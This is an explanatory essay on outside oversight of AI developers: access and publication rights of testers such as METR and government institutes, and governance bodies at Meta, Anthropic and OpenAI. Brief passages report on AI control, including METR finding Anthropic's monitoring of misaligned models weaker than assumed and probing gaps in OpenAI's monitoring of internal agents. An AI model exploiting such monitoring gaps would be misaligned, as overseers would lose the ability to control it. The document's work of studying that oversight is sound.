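The testers also need permission to publish. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, didn't have it at first. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, confidentiality agreements covered its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. The companies also hadn't formally agreed to consider the findings before release, and METR asked people not to call the tests audits.

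A right to publish gives testers some leverage, but it may not be enough to delay a release. If a month's delay would cost the developer $40 million and a critical report would cost it $15 million in lost customers, a company that considers only money will release on time and accept the criticism. Giving testers the power to stop a release would solve this, but no publicly known testing agreement does so. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee holds that power.

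### Five developers and the US government

The US government tests models from five AI developers through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk dates the original agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

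In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI does well on the first two criteria for useful access, which are the model testers get and how early they get it.

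The public sees much less. CAISI's predecessor published joint reports with its British counterpart on two models in late 2024, but most of the roughly 40 evaluations don't appear to be public. The testing also focuses on national security. The agreements are meant to help the government understand what AI can do and how the United States compares with its rivals. They would do little for a tenant who suspects that an AI screening tool unfairly rejected her application.

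Little is public about the agreements' legal force, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer could stop cooperating. The 2024 originals were memoranda of understanding, which often create no legal duties, and the current texts don't appear to be public. NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for a developer that withholds a model and no power to delay a release. It describes the improvements that result from testing as "voluntary".

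A developer might still be reluctant to stop, because the government has other leverage. It buys AI, controls exports and can damage a company's business, as it did when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But the government can use that leverage for its own purposes, and the announcement doesn't commit it to using test results on the public's behalf.

CAISI has an indirect mandate. Voters elect the president, whose commerce secretary directs its work, and its priorities changed after they elected a different president. Whether the change made its tests more useful to a voter depends on what that voter worries about.

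### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies mainly on access that developers grant voluntarily. It belongs to a government department but isn't a regulator, and it can't block a release. The British government's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic isn't legally binding.

AISI publishes more of what it learns. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models, and AISI has also published results for named models. This makes its work more useful to people outside government, but AISI still decides what to release and must protect dangerous details and company secrets.

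Its remit has narrowed, much as CAISI's has. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both governments therefore have skilled testers who may warn about a model that could help with a cyberattack, but others have to look for more ordinary harms.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, which doesn't work for a government, disclosed more about the terms of access in its autumn 2026 reviews of Anthropic than either government has. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

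The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. The public still can't see those examples, but it now knows what the reviewers concluded from them.

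METR had much deeper access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators did not ask to try unreleased models themselves.

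METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

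Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material. The findings did depend on it, since Anthropic had redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and more capable models, before METR had reached a conclusion.

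A reader can check some of the rest. METR's main benchmark analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against this, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic for those scores.

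METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, according to Brinsa. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known that the figure was so close to 2.

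This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

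In an earlier review, METR (2026) also found an error in a February report from Anthropic, which had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of evidence that emerged later. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Parliament asks for the rest

In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

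If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was studying. That is a reason not to publish them, but a committee can read them in private. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee has a formal power to call for documents, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and a subpoena would be harder to refuse.

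Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The later study covered how Anthropic improves its models, which is probably what a developer most wants to hide from its rivals.

### Can the company end the arrangement?

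Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six people received this access and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are a clear improvement on those that Jurkovic and colleagues had accepted.

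Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies to count as independent.

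The point about authority seems right, but the objection about independence is more debatable. METR relies on donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest, and has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in its reviews. One member of the team studying Anthropic received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, according to Bot Mutiny, and that risk gives a tester without guaranteed access a reason to soften its criticism.

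Guaranteed access wouldn't remove every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Unlike an accountant, who can compare a company's books with agreed rules, an AI tester often has to use judgement, which makes it more important that other experts can see the evidence.

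### Promises to use outside testers

AI companies have promised outside testing since at least 2023, when they made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing by independent experts before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not rely on undisclosed work.

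Later promises give the companies wide discretion. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities if it decides that a release warrants it, and "when available and feasible". Because OpenAI judges whether each condition applies, it could skip outside evaluation with little risk of breaking the promise.

In autumn 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Then in November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported. The Paris Call set no deadlines, and Google and Meta didn't sign it.

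### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to involve any, so a developer could apparently meet the reporting requirement by stating that it used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

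SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable. A developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework that outsiders would test every new model for at least 30 days, but gave them only five, the state's attorney general could sue, though a member of the public could not. The developer could avoid this by writing a vaguer framework, or by changing the framework and publishing a justification. A clause like OpenAI's "when available and feasible" would give the attorney general very little to enforce.

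European rules are stricter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, but doesn't require outside testers. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, does require independent evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

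The Act also gives the European Commission powers that no private tester has. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model poses a serious enough risk, the Commission can have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. A tester's bad result could therefore lead to a developer losing its European sales, but only if the Commission decided to act.

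### Researchers without an agreement

Many useful tests don't need a company's help. A researcher could ask a public chatbot for career advice under a hundred names and see whether the answers vary with the user's apparent sex. But some tests may breach a developer's terms of service, and the company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In the United States, it can also be unclear whether a test violates laws against computer intrusion or bypassing copyright protections.

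*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise no lawsuits or account suspensions for researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more, because a suspension costs the company nothing and can end a project overnight. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for this kind of research. It thought many of the obstacles to the research came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't change.

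The EU Code includes a version of the safe harbour. Its signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing models and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. This commitment protects evaluators who get access from a developer under the Code, so it may not help the researcher with a hundred names.

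### Whom testers can speak for

Outside testers bargain with developers, mostly over their own working conditions. METR's right to disclose redactions was a gain for the public, and METR probably got it because its review makes Anthropic's claims more believable. But the public didn't choose METR and can't replace it. METR also hasn't asked for authority to decide which risks people should accept in exchange for better medicines or cheaper software, and it would be a strange choice for that role.

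Outside testing mainly gives the public facts. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done. These facts can also lead developers to fix problems without any bargaining. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and another research group spent three weeks looking for gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, and OpenAI then reported that it had patched the gaps that affected its live systems. METR hasn't verified the patches.

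These facts can be very valuable to other bargainers. In the earlier example of a $10 million penalty, breaking the promise had an expected cost of $3 million when outsiders had a 50% chance of noticing. If that chance were only 5%, the expected cost would be $300,000. A good tester could raise the chance from 5% to 50% without any change in the law or the penalty. But this works only if the tester can tell someone who is able to sue, and the chance stays close to 5% if the evidence is redacted.

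## What power does an outsider's seat on an oversight board carry?

A tester can report that a model is dangerous, but the company still decides whether to release it. Some companies have brought outsiders closer to such decisions by giving them seats on oversight boards, trusts and advisory councils. One of these bodies can replace most of a company's directors, while others can only offer advice. This difference is hard to see in press releases, which tend to stress the bodies' distinguished members and independence.

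An outsider's seat carries more power if the company can't choose or dismiss the person in it and that person's budget doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Members need to see the company's own records, because a presentation about them may leave out the worst parts. The seat's power also depends on which board decisions the company must carry out and who can change the board's rules. A veto over product launches would give a board little power if the company could abolish the veto just before a launch.

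### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then picked the other original members with the company. Members serve three-year terms. The trustees who manage the board's money can remove members for breaking its code of conduct, but not for their rulings on posts.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and can't take the money back. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta therefore can't punish the board by cutting this year's budget, but it can contribute less later. If the board spent $40 million a year, the $150 million would last less than four years, and it would then need more money from Meta.

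The board depends on Meta for information too. In 2021 Meta told the board that cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal, affected only a small number of decisions. The board then learned from a newspaper's report on leaked documents that the system covered millions of users, and it complained publicly that Meta hadn't been fully forthcoming.

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its recommendations about Meta's policies are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

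A recommendation can still matter more than a ruling. In February 2024 the board let Meta leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, so its binding decision changed nothing. But it also advised Meta to label more manipulated media instead of removing it. That April Meta announced that it would, which affected AI-generated images and videos across its platforms.

In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. This is impressive for advice, but the board's tallies have generally included recommendations that Meta carried out only partly or was still working on. The percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight, so an early one to translate Facebook's rules into Punjabi, which was useful and cost Meta little, counts as much as one to suspend a head of government's account.

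Meta's Oversight Board rules on very few posts. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and published about 50 decisions. Meta can also change the rules the board applies. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily, but couldn't reverse the changes.

Meta can't amend the Oversight Board's charter alone, because an amendment also needs the support of a majority of the board and of the trustees. But the charter covers decisions about content and gives the board no power to decide whether Meta trains or releases an AI model.

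### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors of the AI developer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Its directors have to balance that purpose, developing advanced AI responsibly, against the interests of stockholders and of people the company materially affects. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company added the trust to strengthen this structure, and that the trustees' power to elect directors comes from a special class of shares.

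Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026 with these voting rights:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three |
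| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A vote on certain limited matters |

The trust's shares pay no profits. One of its four board seats carries an additional approval requirement, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

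The trustees can't simply order Anthropic not to release a model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says the filing explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. Suppose they learned on Monday that the company would release a dangerous model on Friday. They could advise against it and ask their four directors to oppose it. If the directors refused, the trustees could try to replace them with people who would outvote the other three, but that would be hard to do by Friday. Even then, the board might not have the final say over releasing a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found the prospectus unclear about who does.

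Outsiders can also lose a board majority when a seat goes unfilled. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break most ties. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but after five months they hadn't.

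### Who chooses the trustees?

Zinner reports that the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. One of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. Most listed companies need independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic used an exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on it, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The notice requirement gives her time to object to an appointment but doesn't give the committee a veto.

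The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

No union, charity or community group nominated the trustees, and none can recall them. In July 2026 the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Anthropic (2026) explained that trustees are chosen for their expertise and hold no equity in the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported another appointment in October. Having no shares gives the trustees less reason to favour profit. Bernanke knows a lot about unemployment and may care a great deal about people who lose their jobs to AI, but those people can't replace him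 if he represents them badly.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic's stockholders have always had some way to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the listing, quotes lawyers who worked on the trust describing a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent. The size of that supermajority determines how easily the trust's supporters can block a change. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an older charter, since replaced, in which one route to changing the trust's provisions required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. If founders and staff who supported the trust had held 16% of those votes, they could have blocked that route.

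The listing seems to have moved this power towards insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust is well protected against ordinary investors, because a hedge fund that bought every Class A share would hold only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect anyone without the founders. It is much less protected if the founders and staff want to take a risk that the trustees oppose.

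This may change as the founders leave. Once most have gone and their special share has disappeared, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks its members make it look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

The public can't enforce any of this. The lawyers quoted in the critique of the trust explain that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Delaware law also lets stockholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. At a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $88.91 closing price that Zinner gives for 20 November, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares, so a well-funded charity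 could qualify.

A shareholder's claim against the directors would probably lose. The law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) warned that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Someone who was harmed by a model but owned no shares couldn't bring this kind of claim.

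Even a board with clear legal power can struggle to use it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. Anthropic's trustees could meet the same resistance if they tried to replace directors over a product that staff and investors wanted to release.

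### Councils that only advise

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before it had met. The council was supposed to give advice at four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn.

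Google picked the council's members itself, so nobody outside the company had a reason to defend them. An elected council might have been just as divided, but its critics could have tried to win the next election. Critics of Google's council had to ask the company to change the membership, and Google found it easier to close the council.

In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools, and the board had no power to stop him.

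OpenAI's 2025 Nonprofit Commission was closer to civil society than either of these. Its advisers included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and people who had run large charitable foundations. OpenAI asked them how its nonprofit should use its money, and they consulted hundreds of community organisations. Their July report urged OpenAI to give the nonprofit substantial resources quickly and to involve communities in its work.

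OpenAI followed the commission's advice about money fairly well. It announced a grant fund for nonprofits within days, and in October its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the restructured business. The foundation then made an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks. But the foundation's directors control that money, and most of them also sat on the board of the business. The commission received no power over either board. OpenAI might have given the foundation a large stake without the commission's advice, since two state attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring at the same time.

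### Is a minority seat worth taking?

An outsider with one of seven seats on a company's board will seldom decide a vote. If the other six directors vote independently and each has a 10% chance of opposing management, they split 3–3, leaving the outsider to decide, only about 1.5% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, that rises to about 19%. A good outsider probably makes the most difference through persuasion, which this calculation leaves out. Before a new model is released, a director can ask how it will treat children, and may get a better answer than a protester who asks after the release.

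The seat can also give the outsider early warning of the company's plans. But directors normally have to keep board matters confidential, and they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. An outsider who learned that the company planned to halve its safety team in six months might therefore be unable to tell a union, regulator or large customer that could use the notice to respond. Management may also tell the directors little. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who left in 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

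Critics argue that these seats lend a company approval without giving the outsider any control. A company can truthfully announce that a respected civil rights lawyer sits on its ethics council, and most readers won't ask whether the lawyer opposed the product. Confidentiality makes this worse, because the public can't tell a silent dissenter from a supporter. The record of Axon's board supports both arguments. Its advice kept facial recognition off the company's cameras for years, but its members were still publicly associated with Axon when the chief executive ignored their vote on drones.

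Nine of the board's 12 members then resigned, and Axon paused the drone project within days of announcing it. The resignations probably helped by turning a private defeat into national news, although the plan had already caused an outcry. The effect on Axon's other products was less encouraging. The company set up a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. By then, most of the members who had persuaded Axon to avoid this in 2019 were gone. At Google, Acquisti's withdrawal seems to have achieved little by itself, since the staff petition put far more pressure on the company.

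A member's threat to resign works only while the company values the member's name, and the member can carry it out only once. The threat is also much weaker if the member can't explain publicly why they left. An outsider offered a minority seat should therefore ask for a written right to publish their dissents and their reasons for leaving before agreeing to be named in a press release.

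## What did two state attorneys general obtain from OpenAI?

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, obtained 20 written commitments from OpenAI. One commitment preserves a committee's power to halt the release of a model. An outsider usually needs a company's invitation to join its board, but a state attorney general can seek commitments without one and can sue if the company won't negotiate.

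### Why OpenAI needed their agreement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. To raise money, it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold some of the corporation's shares and fund work in areas such as health care and education.

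A charity's directors can't simply hand its assets to investors. The people a charity is meant to help are often too scattered to protect those assets, so the law gives that job to a public official. In California, the attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

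Either official could have asked a court to block the restructuring. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have been expensive, because SoftBank had announced that it might cut a $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. Bonta and Jennings could therefore offer OpenAI something valuable by promising not to object.

The attorneys general obtained their largest concession in May 2025, months before the final terms, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit's board made this decision after consulting civic leaders and engaging with both attorneys general. Jennings's office credits the two officials' "engagement and prompting" for the decision.

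### What the nonprofit coalitions wanted

Two coalitions had been pressing the attorneys general to go further. Not For Private Gain, whose leaders included a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, asked them in *An Open Letter* to stop the restructuring and preserve the nonprofit's control. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, LAist reported. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

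Neither coalition got its main demand. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares OpenAI's old structure with its first proposal and the final result.

| Subject | Before | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | No more than a minority shareholder has | Appoints the company's directors and can block actions on safety grounds |
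| Mission before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | Only through its safety powers and choice of directors |

The nonprofit's share rose from 2% to 26%, but it gave up its right to all profits above the cap on investors' returns. Suppose that cap would have been $500 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually made $400 billion in profit, the nonprofit would get $104 billion under the new structure and $8 billion under the old one. If OpenAI made $2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $520 billion under the new structure and more than $1.5 trillion under the old one. The new terms are better for the public if OpenAI does fairly well and worse if it becomes one of the most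 profitable companies in history.

The nonprofit's right to more shares could offset some of this loss, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many. The nonprofit gets them only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

### The California memorandum

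Paragraph 8 is probably the most important of the 28 paragraphs in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security issues, and bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

For example, suppose tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and fixing this would cost $2 billion in delayed sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $2 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. They can still consider profit in other decisions, possibly including whether to lobby against a safety law. OpenAI hasn't published how it decides what counts as a safety issue.

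Under paragraphs 9 to 11, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

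Several other paragraphs are meant to make the nonprofit more independent and keep outsiders informed:

- Paragraph 14 requires a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year.
- Paragraph 17 requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Paragraph 18 makes senior company staff available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and promises the office timely information.
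- Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a significant cut in its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice gives Bonta's office three weeks to study a deal and, if necessary, go to court, though it doesn't give him a veto. Under paragraph 20, the nonprofit has to pay for any experts he hires to review the deal.

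Jennings set out Delaware's terms in a separate Statement of No Objection. They closely match California's on the mission, the committee, the second director and notice of major changes. The main difference is that only California's terms protect the location of the headquarters. Having two agreements is useful because either official can act if the other loses interest.

### Who could take OpenAI to court?

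OpenAI can't drop the California memorandum on its own, the way Google dropped its pledge on AI weapons. Under paragraph 27, both sides must agree in writing to end it, and under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The only parties to the agreement are the attorney general, acting for the people of California, and OpenAI's nonprofit, and paragraph 23 applies the terms only to them. A Californian who thought the committee had ignored a danger would therefore find it very hard to sue as a third-party beneficiary, and would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

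If OpenAI published its annual report six months late, a judge could order it to publish, but the memorandum sets no fixed penalty for the delay. Proving a breach is the harder problem. Anyone can check paragraph 14 by counting directors, but paragraph 8 concerns the directors' reasons for a decision. A director worried about revenue can vote to release a model and write down only arguments about the mission.

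The attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

Reopening the whole deal would be difficult. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit it because of evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bonta can't terminate the memorandum alone. But his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, so proof that it hid one would give him a much stronger case.

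### The first year

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony at the same trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee intervened. The committee could already halt releases before the memorandum, so some of these delays might have happened without the attorneys general, who contributed by making that power much harder to remove.

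OpenAI appointed the second director, Paul Christiano, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

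The critics have a point, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the nonprofit had to decide whether to remove a company director for neglecting safety, most of the voters would be that director's colleagues, and some might have supported the decisions being faulted. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, which seems a weak remedy.

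Some directors have other conflicts. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman and another director held shares in Cerebras. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board judge whether a director's outside interests are a problem.

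The first annual report doesn't seem to be public yet. Not For Private Gain expected it around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no due date, so OpenAI might argue it has until the end of the year.

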